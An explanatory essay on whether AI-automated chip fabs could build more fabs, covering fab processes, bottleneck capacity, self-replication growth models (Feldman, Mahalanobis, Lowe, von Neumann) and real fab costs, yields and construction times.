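# Can chip factories build chip factories? Self-replicating production and the limits of fab output

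## What a chip factory makes, and what it is made of

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 mm across. Fabs produce the processors and memory inside phones, cars and data centres, and AI now accounts for much of their business. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is by far the largest maker of processors. High-performance computing, a category that covers AI and some other heavy workloads, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

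AI systems run on chips, and people currently build and run the fabs that make those chips. If AI and robots took over that work, more chips would mean more AI workers, who could build more fabs, which would make still more chips. Would chip output then grow explosively?

Several people close to AI development think chip factories might build more chip factories. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagined a first million humanoid robots running the whole supply chain, from mining to manufacturing, and building more robots and fabs. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, call this the chip production feedback loop. They think it about 80% likely that the loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself, provided that regulation or conflict does not get in the way. They also expect it to start later than the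 loops in AI software and chip design, and to have the longest delays, because new fabs take years to build. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from US industrial accounts that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Most economists expect a few percentage points of growth at best, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. The disagreement is partly about how capable AI will become, which Binder assumes. The rest is about machinery, and assessing it requires knowing what goes on inside a fab.

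### From blank wafer to finished chip

Fabs generally buy their wafers. Five companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea supply the vast majority, according to the University of Illinois' *Computer creation and supply chains*. These suppliers refine silicon until at most one atom in 100 billion is an impurity, melt it, let it solidify slowly into a single large crystal, and slice the crystal with diamond wire.

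A fab builds circuitry on each wafer one layer at a time, repeating a cycle that Li (2023) describes in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a guide for the Dutch toolmaker ASML. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, and the fab coats it with resist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects ultraviolet light onto the resist using a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the pattern. The usual kind of resist becomes soluble where the light strikes it, so a developer washes those parts away, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material beneath. An implanter may fire ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. The fab then strips off the leftover resist and starts the next layer, which it has to align with the previous one to within nanometres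 (millionths of a millimetre). It does this using marks etched into the wafer at the start, according to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*.

The finest patterns require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Lenses cannot focus this light, so the machine uses mirrors, and it makes the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with powerful lasers. ASML took more than 30 years to turn the concept into a machine fit for commercial production and, according to the University of Illinois account, was still the only successful supplier in 2026. Chipmakers use EUV at the leading edge, meaning the most advanced generation in volume production. TSMC's newest generation in commercial production is called "2-nanometer", according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).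 These names are labels for generations of technology and do not give the physical size of every feature.

Chips have dozens of layers, and some memory designs have as many as 175. The number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Li puts it in the thousands, while Newport's *Semiconductor Manufacturing* gives more than 1,000 for the 7 nm generation, which is no longer the newest. Each step has to go almost perfectly. If each of 1,000 steps independently spoiled one chip in a thousand, only about 37% of the chips would survive. Fabs therefore inspect and measure wafers throughout the process and closely track the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer may carry a few dozen large chips or thousands of small ones. After the last layer, a diamond saw cuts them apart, and a packaging plant mounts the good ones on a base that connects them to the rest of a computer.

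A very large fab has about 250,000 wafers in process and finishes about 100,000 a month, according to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*, so the average wafer takes about two and a half months to process. Wafers spend most of that time waiting, according to EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website. They wait because of how a fab shares out its machines.

### Why the slowest group of machines sets the output

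A fab has groups of similar machines rather than a separate machine for every step, and a wafer goes back to the same groups for layer after layer. Engineers call this re-entrant flow. *Hybrid ASP-based multi-objective scheduling of semiconductor manufacturing processes (Extended version)* (2023) stresses that, as a result, wafers at quite different stages of completion compete for the same machines. The standard simulated fab used in *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) has 1,314 machines and makes ten products, each of which needs between 242 and 583 processing steps.

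The capacity of a fab is the most wafers it can start each month. Every group of machines puts a ceiling on that number:

ceiling of a group = (machines in the group × wafers per machine per hour × working hours per month) ÷ visits each wafer makes to the group

A fab can process only as many wafers a month as its most limited group of machines can support. In an invented example, a lithography group has 20 machines, each handling 150 wafers an hour for 600 working hours a month, which gives 1.8 million passes. If each wafer needs 40 passes, the group can support 45,000 wafers a month. An etching group has 60 machines, each handling 25 wafers an hour for the same 600 hours, which gives 900,000 passes. Each wafer needs 30 of these, so the etching group, and therefore the fab, can support only 30,000 wafers a month. Adding ten lithography machines would not increase the fab's capacity, but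 adding 30 etching machines would raise it to 45,000, with both groups at their limit.

Real fabs show the same effect. BCG's *For Chip Makers, Productivity Is an Untapped Source of Resilience* describes a benchmarking study in which a poor configuration cut the use of one group of etching machines by 5%, which reduced capacity by more than 50,000 wafers a year. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, reports that removing some machines from one group would have lowered the output of a customer's entire fab, so the customer asked for ways to run the remaining machines faster.

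A single figure for capacity simplifies somewhat, because a complicated chip makes more visits to the tool groups than a simple one and may load them in different proportions. Fordyce, Fournier and colleagues (2012) complained that planners' representation of capacity was "stuck in time" because planners so often reduced it to wafer starts. The industry still uses wafer starts, which work well enough for comparing large fabs.

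Because of this ceiling, a fab expands by adding whole sets of machines. Once a well-planned fab is running near its limit, doubling its output takes roughly twice as many machines in nearly every group, and a shortage of one kind leaves the others partly idle.

### Two lists

The table sets what leaves a fab beside what a fab consists of, together with the supplies it uses up.

| What leaves the fab | What the fab consists of, or uses up |
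|---|---|
| Wafers of processor chips | Building and cleanroom (the dust-free hall where the machines stand) |
| Wafers of memory chips | Lithography machines |
| Scrapped wafers and waste | Deposition, etching, implanting and inspection machines |
| | Pipes, pumps and cooling |
| | Power supply |
| | Masks, blank wafers, resist, gases and other chemicals |
| | Trained staff |

A fab makes almost none of the things it is made of. A workshop with a lathe can make many of the parts for another lathe, but a fab cannot make the mirrors, pumps or steel beams it needs. However many wafers it ships in a month, it ends the month with the same number of lithography machines. Those machines set its rate of production, so its total output grows linearly instead of compounding.

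A fab building also can't make chips until its machines are installed. TSMC has finished the structure of its second fab in Arizona and is now installing the machines, with production due in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Owning the right machines isn't enough either, because chipmaking has a great many steps, each sensitive to small details. The steps are not very secret, yet three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) make the vast majority of the world's processors. The row for trained staff therefore includes a lot of experience that a newcomer can't simply buy.

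In March 2026 Elon Musk announced the Terafab, a plant in Austin, Texas, that would make chips for his companies' cars, spacecraft and humanoid robots. CBS News' *What is Elon Musk's Terafab chip project?* reports that he wants to make processors and memory, package and test them, and produce the masks, all in one place. Making the masks there would move one item across the table. Musk expects an "incredibly fast recursive loop", but the loop he describes would improve chip designs, not produce lithography machines. The Terafab would depend on ASML for those. *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes the analyst Stacy Rasgon, who thinks a new customer would probably wait a couple of years for one. Musk has spoken of starting at 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reaching 1 million. The second figure is about what the industry association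 SEMI expected the whole world's capacity at 7 nm and below to reach in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025). Reaching it would therefore take roughly enough machines to equip a second advanced chip industry.

### Three ways chips help to build fabs

Chips do contribute to the right-hand column, though indirectly, and they do so by three routes.

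Chips are parts in the machines they control, such as lithography machines and the robots that carry wafers or weld pipes, but they are a small part of any such machine. According to Binder, a humanoid robot uses much the same parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. Doubling the supply of chips would double the supply of robots only if everything else in the robot were already plentiful.

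Chips also earn revenue, which buys machines. TSMC has kept its 2026 capital spending budget at between $60 billion and $64 billion and is building 20 new fabs, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). The industry grows this way today, which works as long as somebody else can make the machines. If the toolmakers are already at full capacity, extra spending by chipmakers will at first raise prices or lengthen the queue, and will add machines only once the toolmakers have expanded.

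Finally, chips run AI, and AI may come to do the work of building and operating fabs. Altman, Davidson and colleagues, and Binder all have this route in mind. Binder argues that the supply of workers has always held back physical production, because nobody can manufacture a worker. Robots and the chips that direct them are capital goods (equipment used to produce other things), so an economy can make more of them just as it makes more trucks. AI labour replaces the trained staff in the table, but the economy still has to produce everything in the other rows. AI and robots could also work in the industries that supply fabs, such as mines, steelworks and mirror factories, so Binder considers the whole economy rather than the chip industry alone. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* states that growth is then limited by how fast physical capital can reproduce itself.

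The Soft Machines blog post *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future* calls Altman's vision "profoundly unimaginative" because it merely puts humanoid robots where factory workers now stand. This is a fair criticism of Altman's vision, but it weakens the argument about growth less, since Binder himself expects automated factories to drop workstations designed for human hands and thinks production would expand faster as a result.

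SEMI forecasts that capacity at 7 nm and below will grow by 14% a year to 2028, SemiMedia reports. At that rate, capacity doubles in a little over five years, compared with about one year for Binder's automated economy.

Estimating how fast chip output could grow if production machinery made more production machinery first requires separating output that accumulates from output that compounds. It also requires measuring a fab's cost, output and construction time, and tracing its machines to the firms that make them and to those firms' suppliers. With that information, one can define the boundary of a system that could copy itself and calculate how fast it would grow. The last steps are to compare this rate with the fastest expansions that industries have achieved and to ask which delays AI could shorten.

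## Telling linear output from compounding growth

A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month makes 600,000 a year. After two years it has made 1.2 million and after three years 1.8 million, so its total output grows linearly, by the same amount every year. The stock of chips in use stops rising once old chips begin to fail. If chips last five years, production from the sixth year onwards only replaces failed chips, and the stock stays at 3 million wafers' worth unless someone builds another fab.

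### Toolmakers that stay the same size

Suppose the firms that make fab machinery can equip two fabs of this size a year and never expand. Starting from nothing, the industry has two fabs after one year, 10 after five years and 20 after ten. The number of fabs grows linearly, and so does annual wafer output. The total number of wafers ever made grows faster, roughly with the square of time, because each year's production exceeds the last. It reaches about 15 million after five years and 60 million after ten.

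Linear growth can look explosive early on. An industry that adds two fabs a year doubles when it goes from two to four, but grows only 10% when it goes from 20 to 22. A few quick doublings are therefore weak evidence of compounding, in which the percentage growth rate holds up as the industry gets larger instead of falling every year. If fabs wear out after 20 years, this industry never has more than 40.

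India once planned something similar for fertiliser. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis described a factory, then being set up, that after four or five years would make enough machinery for India to open one new ammonium sulphate plant every year. Annual fertiliser output would then rise each year by the output of one plant. For it to rise faster, India would have needed more machinery factories.

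### Toolmakers that expand toolmaking

Now suppose the toolmakers set aside a fifth of their output to equip more toolmaking plants. For simplicity, assume that toolmaking plants could duplicate themselves in one year if they did nothing else. Toolmaking capacity then grows at 20% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles about every three and a half years. The toolmakers can supply less equipment to fabs at first, but that supply also grows at 20% a year.

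The table compares the number of fabs under three policies, starting each time with toolmakers that could equip two fabs a year.

| Years elapsed | Toolmakers never expand | A fifth of output goes into toolmaking | Half of output goes into toolmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| 10 | 20 | 51 | 295 |

Expanding the toolmakers means fewer fabs in the short run. If a fifth of output goes into toolmaking, the industry catches up after a little over two years; if half does, it takes about two and a half years. After that the gap widens quickly. The example ignores land, staff, silicon and customers, so the figure of 295 fabs is not a forecast, but it shows how much depends on the share of machine-making that goes into more machine-making.

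### What a construction lag costs

New plants do not open on the day that work on them starts. The construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capacity and getting the first output from it. Let K be toolmaking capacity, L the lag in years, and b the amount of new toolmaking capacity that each unit of existing capacity makes in a year. In the example with a fifth of output reinvested, b is 0.2. The capacity that opens today comes from work that began L years ago, when the industry had only K(t − L) to do it with. Capacity therefore grows at the rate

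dK/dt = b·K(t − L)

Steady growth at a rate r means that K(t) = K₀·exp(rt), where exp(x) is the number 2.718 raised to the power x. Substituting this on both sides gives

r·K₀·exp(rt) = b·K₀·exp(rt − rL)

and dividing through by K₀·exp(rt) leaves

r = b·exp(−rL)

The factor exp(−rL) is the industry's size when it started the work, as a fraction of its size when the work is finished. The faster an industry grows, the more a given lag slows it. Because r appears on both sides of the equation, trial and error is the quickest way to solve it by hand. With b = 1 and L = 1, a guess of r = 0.5 makes the right-hand side 0.61, a guess of 0.6 makes it 0.55, and the two sides are equal at 0.567. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by r.

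| b (new capacity per unit of capacity per year) | L (lag in years) | r (growth rate) | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.43 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.73 |

Doubling b shortens the doubling time more than halving the lag L does when b times L is below about 2.8, and less when it is above. With b = 1 and a lag of two years, capacity doubles every 1.63 years. Halving the lag cuts this to 1.22 years, and doubling b cuts it to 1.15. If the lag is instead four years, halving it gives a doubling time of 1.63 years, while doubling b gives 1.73. An industry that reproduces itself slowly therefore gains little from quicker construction. With b = 0.2 and a lag of two years, capacity doubles every 4.7 years. Halving the lag reduces this only to 4.1 years, while doubling b reduces it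 to 2.8 years.

An industry can double its capacity in less time than it takes to build a plant. With b = 1 and a lag of two years, for example, capacity doubles every 1.63 years. This is possible because the industry starts new plants all the time, and at that pace the capacity under construction is about 1.35 times the capacity in operation.

An industry with the same b and lag that begins to reinvest for the first time takes a while to reach that pace. Nothing new opens for two years, and the first doubling takes three years. The second takes about 1.7 years and the third about 1.6. An observer who measured only the first few years would underestimate the eventual growth rate.

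The equation understates growth by assuming that builders commit all of a plant's resources on the first day. If they commit them gradually, they can use the machinery elsewhere in the meantime. The equation also ignores wear, which slows growth. If a tenth of capacity wears out every year, the right-hand side falls by 0.1, and the doubling time for b = 1 and L = 2 rises from 1.63 years to about 1.9.

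### A fab that could copy itself

Suppose a fab's output could serve as any part of another fab, down to the pumps and the concrete. The growth rate would still depend on how long the fab took to produce the physical equivalent of one complete fab. If that took four years, b would be 0.25 and the number of fabs would double every 2.8 years with no construction lag, or every 3.9 years with a two-year lag. If it took 40 years, doubling would take almost 28 years even without a lag, although the fab could produce every part of its own copy.

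While all the output goes into copies, none of it reaches customers as chips. If one such fab has a payback time of four years, no construction lag and an output of 600,000 wafers a year, how many wafers can its owner deliver in 12 years?

| What the owner does | Wafers delivered in 12 years | Fabs at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers everything | 7.2 million | 1 |
| Delivers half and puts half into copies | 8.4 million | 4.5 |
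| Copies for eight years, then delivers everything | 17.7 million | 7.4 |

No plan delivers more wafers by that date than copying for eight years and then stopping. Making a copy uses up four years of one fab's output, so it is worthwhile only if the copy will then have more than four years left to produce wafers. An owner who needs as many chips as possible within the next four years should not copy at all. Plans for explosive growth therefore require somebody either to go without chips now in exchange for many more later or to fund the expansion from outside.

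### The Feldman–Mahalanobis model

Economists worked out this trade-off decades before the first chips. Grigory Feldman, who worked for the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, wanted to know how fast a country's consumption could grow and how that growth depended on its industries. *National Income and Its Growth* (Feldman, 1928) divides the economy into two sectors. One supplies consumer goods at their current level and offsets the wear on its own equipment. The other makes everything needed for expansion, including new equipment for itself.

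In Feldman's model the machinery in the expansion sector sets the pace. Call the capital in that sector Kᵤ, the capital in the consumption sector Kₚ, and the yearly output of the expansion sector per unit of its capital S. The economy then gains S·Kᵤ of new capital each year. If both sectors are to grow at the same rate, this new capital has to be enough to enlarge the whole stock, Kᵤ + Kₚ, by that rate. Hence

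growth rate = S × Kᵤ / (Kᵤ + Kₚ)

Feldman used S = 0.485 in one of his examples. Growth is 8.1% a year with one unit of capital in the expansion sector for every five in the consumption sector, and 16.2% with one for every two. It can never exceed 48.5%, the rate at which the expansion sector would grow if it were the entire economy. Feldman also noticed that once the expansion sector has about twice as much capital as the consumption sector, enlarging its share further adds little to growth.

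The planner cannot simply move capital from one sector to the other because, as Feldman pointed out, nobody can build a rolling mill with a weaving loom. A country that starts with few machine-making plants has to use them to make more. Equipment also wears out, so the share going into machine-making has a minimum. In *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model*, machine-making grows only if it adds more capacity to itself each year than it loses.

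Feldman assumed a closed economy with all the workers and skills the plan required. He said that if labour is limited, output grows only as fast as output per worker allows. He also acknowledged that raw materials limit how intensively a country can use its existing plants.

Mahalanobis reached much the same model in the 1950s, and HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought, describes the two as formally equivalent. He divided each year's investment into a share for industries making capital goods and a share for industries making consumer goods. Mahalanobis used the model to choose shares that would let India's economy grow by about 5% a year. In the equations given by Katano, in *Some Characteristics of Professor Mahalanobis' Growth Model*, investment grows each year by

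share of investment going to capital goods × yearly output gained per unit of that investment

This product plays the same part as b in the lag equation, so a planner can raise b either by making machinery more productive or by using more of it to make machines. Mahalanobis put the output gained per unit of investment at 0.20 for capital goods and between 0.35 and 1.25 for consumer goods, so investing in capital goods raises national income less at first. With values of 0.20 and 0.35, and investment starting at a tenth of national income, a country that puts 60% of its investment into capital goods initially grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 3.2% for one that puts in 20%. The first country's national income overtakes the second's in the seventh year, but its output of consumer goods does so only in the seventeenth.

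Critics such as Shigeto Tsuru and Amartya Sen objected that Mahalanobis had left out demand. Katano added a savings rule and found that the growth path stayed the same if people saved as much of each increase in income as the plan required. For an automated chip industry, the corresponding question is whether customers and investors would accept so long a wait. Mahalanobis calculated the number of jobs a plan would create from the capital needed per worker, so the supply of workers did not limit the plan. The basic model also assumes no foreign trade, constant productivity in each sector and plants that always run at full capacity, and it does not account for shortages of ore or land.

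India lacked the foreign currency to keep importing machinery, so Mahalanobis's policy was to build the country's own capacity to make machines first.

### The machines that make their own kind

Both models treat machine-making as one block, but a firm may make machines and still be unable to use any of them to expand. *Structural Analysis of Real Capital Formation* (Lowe, 1955) divides equipment into primary equipment, which makes equipment, and secondary equipment, which makes consumer goods. The economist Adolph Lowe argued that machine tools are the only capital goods that can reproduce themselves, and they are the first bottleneck in any rapid expansion. With labour and materials, they make other equipment "as well as their own kind", which he compared to the way animals and plants multiply.

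In Lowe's scheme, a lithography machine belongs with the secondary equipment, because it prints chips and can't grind a mirror or mill a steel frame. ASML therefore can't expand by keeping some of the machines it makes. It needs machine tools, optical workshops and buildings, which come from other firms, and those firms need machine tools too. The example in which toolmakers reinvest a fifth of their output works only if "toolmakers" includes this whole chain. Lowe admitted that the line between his groups is not absolute, since coal, steel and some machine tools serve both purposes. Chips do too, because they go into the controls of machine tools.

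Lowe also traced how an economy whose plants are all busy would expand. People first have to consume less. Fewer consumer goods means less wear on the equipment that makes them, so some of the primary equipment that used to produce replacements becomes free. This freed equipment makes more primary equipment, then the enlarged stock makes more secondary equipment, and only then does the output of consumer goods rise above its old level. The minimum time is

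g × mₐ + f × m_b + m_z

where mₐ, m_b and m_z are the times needed to turn raw materials into finished primary equipment, secondary equipment and consumer goods, and g and f are the numbers of rounds of production needed in the first two. In Lowe's example the labour force grows by a fifth, the capital stock equals two periods' output, a tenth of it wears out each period, and people save a tenth of their income. The economy then needs about 3.3 rounds to enlarge its primary equipment, which Lowe rounds up to four. His formula for secondary equipment gives five more rounds with the same figures. Saving 20% of income would reduce the two numbers to about 2.1 and 2.5. So a long chain of suppliers takes several production times end to end, and the slowest product at each level sets the length of a round.

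Saving so much is risky because, once the expansion ends, the economy may have more primary equipment than it needs for replacements, and some of it will stand idle. Lowe estimates that an economy that saves 10%, with a capital stock of three periods' output and a tenth of it wearing out each period, would have to expand by about a quarter to keep all the new equipment in use. A machine-tool maker that doubts that a chip boom will last therefore has a good reason not to double its plant.

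Lowe's assumptions about labour differ from Feldman's. He starts with a fixed number of extra workers, and growth stops once they all have equipment to work with. Workers can easily change jobs, for example from weaving to steelmaking, but looms can't be turned into steel mills. Each product needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Natural resources are free and never run short in his calculations.

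### Von Neumann's growth rate

When many industries supply each other, it is no longer obvious which share of which output matters. The mathematician John von Neumann gave a general answer in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), which he had first presented at Princeton in 1932. He described an economy as a list of processes, each of which takes in certain quantities of goods and yields certain quantities one period later. Machines count as both inputs and outputs, because a machine that helps to make steel still exists afterwards, though somewhat worn.

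If every process grows by the same factor each period, the economy grows but its proportions stay the same. Von Neumann called this factor the coefficient of expansion. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* states the constraint on it, which is that nobody can use more of a good today than the economy produced yesterday. For a given mix of processes, the factor is the lowest ratio, across all goods, of output to the amount used up or tied up in production. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate that any mix can achieve. If the best factor is 1.5, the rate is 50% per period.

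An invented economy with two goods, machines and steel, is small enough to solve by hand. Each process takes a year.

| Process | Goods at the start of the year | Goods at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-building | 1 machine, 1 tonne of steel | 2 machines |
| Steelmaking | 1 machine | 1 machine, 1.5 tonnes of steel |

Let x be the fraction of machines that build machines, so that 1 − x make steel. The number of machines then grows by a factor of 1 + x. For every machine in the economy, machine-building uses x tonnes of steel and steelmaking supplies 1.5(1 − x), so steel can grow by a factor of 1.5(1 − x)/x. Raising x speeds up the growth of machines and slows that of steel. The lower of the two factors is therefore highest where they are equal:

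1 + x = 1.5(1 − x)/x

Multiplying out gives x² + 2.5x − 1.5 = 0, whose positive solution is x = 0.5. Half the machines should build machines, and the economy grows by 50% a year. Starting with 100 machines and 50 tonnes of steel, 50 machines use all the steel to build 50 more, and the other 50 make 75 tonnes of new steel. The next year starts with 150 machines and 75 tonnes, one and a half times as much of both.

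Setting 60 machines to build machines would raise the stock to 160 in a year, but that growth rate could not last. The 40 steelmaking machines would supply only 60 tonnes of steel for the next year, when the same plan would need 96. Setting only 40 to build machines gives 40% growth and leaves a surplus of steel.

Von Neumann also proved that the growth factor equals the interest factor, which is the factor by which money grows in a period at prices that leave no profit beyond interest. In the example, a machine costs three times as much as a tonne of steel, say 3 and 1. A machine-builder then turns goods worth 4 into two machines worth 6 in total, and a steelmaker turns goods worth 3 into goods worth 4.5, so both earn 50%.

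A fab on its own has a coefficient of expansion of at most 1, because it adds nothing to its own stock of machines. A set of industries can grow by itself only if it produces every good it uses. QuantEcon calls a set of goods "independent" if an economy can produce them without using anything from outside the set. Finding such a set for chips requires tracing the suppliers far beyond ASML.

Von Neumann's model also accounts for construction lags by splitting a long process into one-period stages and treating the unfinished product as another good. If new machines in the example need a second year before they can work, growth falls from 50% to about 38%.

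Making goods for delivery slows growth too. If a fifth of the machines always make chips, and neither machine-building nor steelmaking needs those chips, growth falls from 50% to about 41% and the doubling time rises from 1.7 to 2.0 years. This economy grows fastest when it makes no chips. Similarly, according to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, if owners consume part of their profits, the growth rate equals the interest rate multiplied by the share of profits they save.

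Von Neumann assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles the output. He also assumed that workers receive only the necessities of life, which count as inputs, that the economy reinvests everything else, and that labour and natural resources are unlimited. The assumption about labour was far from true of any economy in 1932. It would nearly hold if robots could do all the work, as Altman and Binder imagine, because robots would then be among the inputs and outputs of each process. Natural resources could still limit growth. If every process needs a certain metal in fixed proportion, and its supply can grow by only 3% a year, the whole economy can grow by only 3% a year until somebody finds a process that uses less of it.

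## What a fab costs, produces and takes to build

The growth equations require data from real fabs on what a new one costs, how much it produces, and how many years it takes to reach full output. Many of the most recent figures come from TSMC, whose executives answer investors' questions every quarter.

### The price of a leading-edge fab

In July 2026 TSMC promised another $100 billion for its Arizona site, bringing the total there to $265 billion. C.C. Wei, the company's chairman and chief executive, said the new money would probably pay for four or more fabs (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). That averages $25 billion or less per fab. Some of these plants will package chips, which takes less capital than making wafers, so $25 billion is a reasonable but rough figure for a wafer fab.

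Most of the cost of a fab is equipment. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the building at 20–40% of the cost of a fab on a new site. For a $25 billion fab, that means $5–10 billion for the building and $15–20 billion for the equipment.

These are prices for the United States, where building a fab costs about twice as much as in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Chipmakers buy their machines from the same few suppliers wherever they build, so most of the difference is probably in construction. If the building cost half as much in Taiwan and the machines cost the same, the fab would cost $20 billion to $22.5 billion there.

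Estimators usually want the cost per thousand wafers of monthly capacity, because fabs vary so much in size. TSMC does not publish this figure. A $25 billion fab costs $500 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity if it starts 50,000 wafers a month, but $1 billion if it starts only 25,000. An estimate of how much capacity a given budget will add can therefore be wrong by a factor of two, apart from any error in its assumptions about AI.

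The cost of capacity is also rising. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that capacity for a thousand wafers a month costs substantially more for the 2 nm generation than for 3 nm, and will cost even more for A14, the generation due in 2028. He attributed the increases to more expensive machines and more complicated processes.

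The industry used to sum up this trend as Rock's law, after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. It holds that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. A leading fab cost roughly $1 billion in the mid-1990s, so 30 years of doubling at that rate would have brought the price to about $180 billion. A price of $25 billion implies a doubling about every six and a half years, before adjusting for inflation or the larger size of new fabs.

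Rising costs make spending a poor measure of expansion. TSMC's capital spending will roughly double between 2024 and 2026. If a thousand wafers of capacity cost 30% more in 2026 than in 2024, spending in 2026 would add only about 1.6 times as much capacity as spending in 2024. For the higher price, customers get more circuitry on each wafer of a newer generation. Wei expects A14 to fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area than 2 nm does.

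### From wafers to finished chips

The number of chips that a fab gets from 600,000 wafers a year depends mainly on their size. The processors that run AI are among the largest chips anyone makes, often about 800 square millimetres, which is close to the most that an EUV machine can print in one exposure. Each such piece of silicon is called a die. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

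dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A the area of a die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. With d = 300 mm and A = 800 mm², the terms are 88.4 and 23.6, so the wafer holds 64 whole dies.

Some of them will not work. In the simplest model of yield, defects land on the wafer at random, and a single defect ruins a die. If there are D defects per square centimetre on average, then

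yield = exp(−A × D)

with A now in square centimetres. Large dies suffer most because each offers a bigger target. The defect densities in the table are assumptions, since chipmakers keep their own figures secret.

| Die | Defects per cm² | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working dies per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI processor, 800 mm² | 0.1 | 64 | 45% | 29 | 17 million |
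| AI processor, 800 mm² | 0.05 | 64 | 67% | 43 | 26 million |
| Phone processor, 100 mm² | 0.1 | 640 | 90% | 579 | 347 million |

Halving the defects would let this fab make almost 50% more AI processors with the same machines. A gain this large is possible only once or twice, because yield cannot exceed 100%. The model also underestimates the yield of real AI chips, because designers include spare circuits, so a manufacturer can often switch off a faulty part and sell the rest.

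There may be far fewer finished products than working dies. Some AI processors combine two large dies, so 17 million dies would make about 8.6 million processors, and each processor also needs memory chips from other fabs. Packaging can delay all of them. In July, TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that, according to Wei, it limited his customers' growth. Chip-testing machines were also in short supply.

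### From ground-breaking to full output

In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, and said several times that there are "no shortcuts". Ramping up means raising production from the first saleable wafers to full capacity.

VerWey measured the first part of this period for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. Production started an average of 682 days, or a little over 22 months, after construction began.

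| Region | Average days, all fabs | Average days, fabs starting at least 100,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 666 |
| South Korea | 620 | 664 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 731 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | – |
| China | 701 | 655 |
| Americas | 736 | – |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 720 |

Very large fabs took only slightly longer to build than the average fab in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and less time than the average in China and Southeast Asia. Some of these groups are tiny (Taiwan had four large fabs, for example), but the pattern makes sense because more crews can work at once on a bigger site. An industry with enough builders and machines could therefore add more capacity at once without waiting much longer.

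The averages make the industry look slightly faster than it is, because they leave out permits and the ramp to full output, and cover only projects that had started production by the end of 2020, which excludes abandoned fabs. But they also leave out extensions to existing fabs, which can be quicker. In April 2026 TSMC announced a new 3 nm fab within its existing cluster at Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027.

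American fabs have become slower to build. VerWey found that the average construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when the average in Taiwan was 642. Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs, estimates a wider gap. According to Tom's Hardware, it puts construction at 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and crews do not build around the clock.

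A presidential advisory council found in 2017 that permits for larger American projects could take 12 to 18 months, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Officials have a lot to review because a fab may use around five million gallons of water a day, as much electricity as 50,000 homes, and many hazardous chemicals. Opposition from residents can add to the delay. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* describes delays at a Micron memory fab in New York and two other plants, and puts the cost of the delays at $5 million a day.

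Once it has permission, the owner goes through a sequence of jobs that overlap only in part:

| Stage | Typical length | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 12–18 months for large US projects | Detailed design, hiring, orders for machines |
| Shell, cleanroom, installation and qualification | 2–3 years to first production | Suppliers build the machines, and new staff train at an older fab |
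| Ramp to full output | 1–2 years | Installation of further machines, work on yield |
| One wafer's passage through the fab | About two and a half months | Thousands of other wafers are in process |

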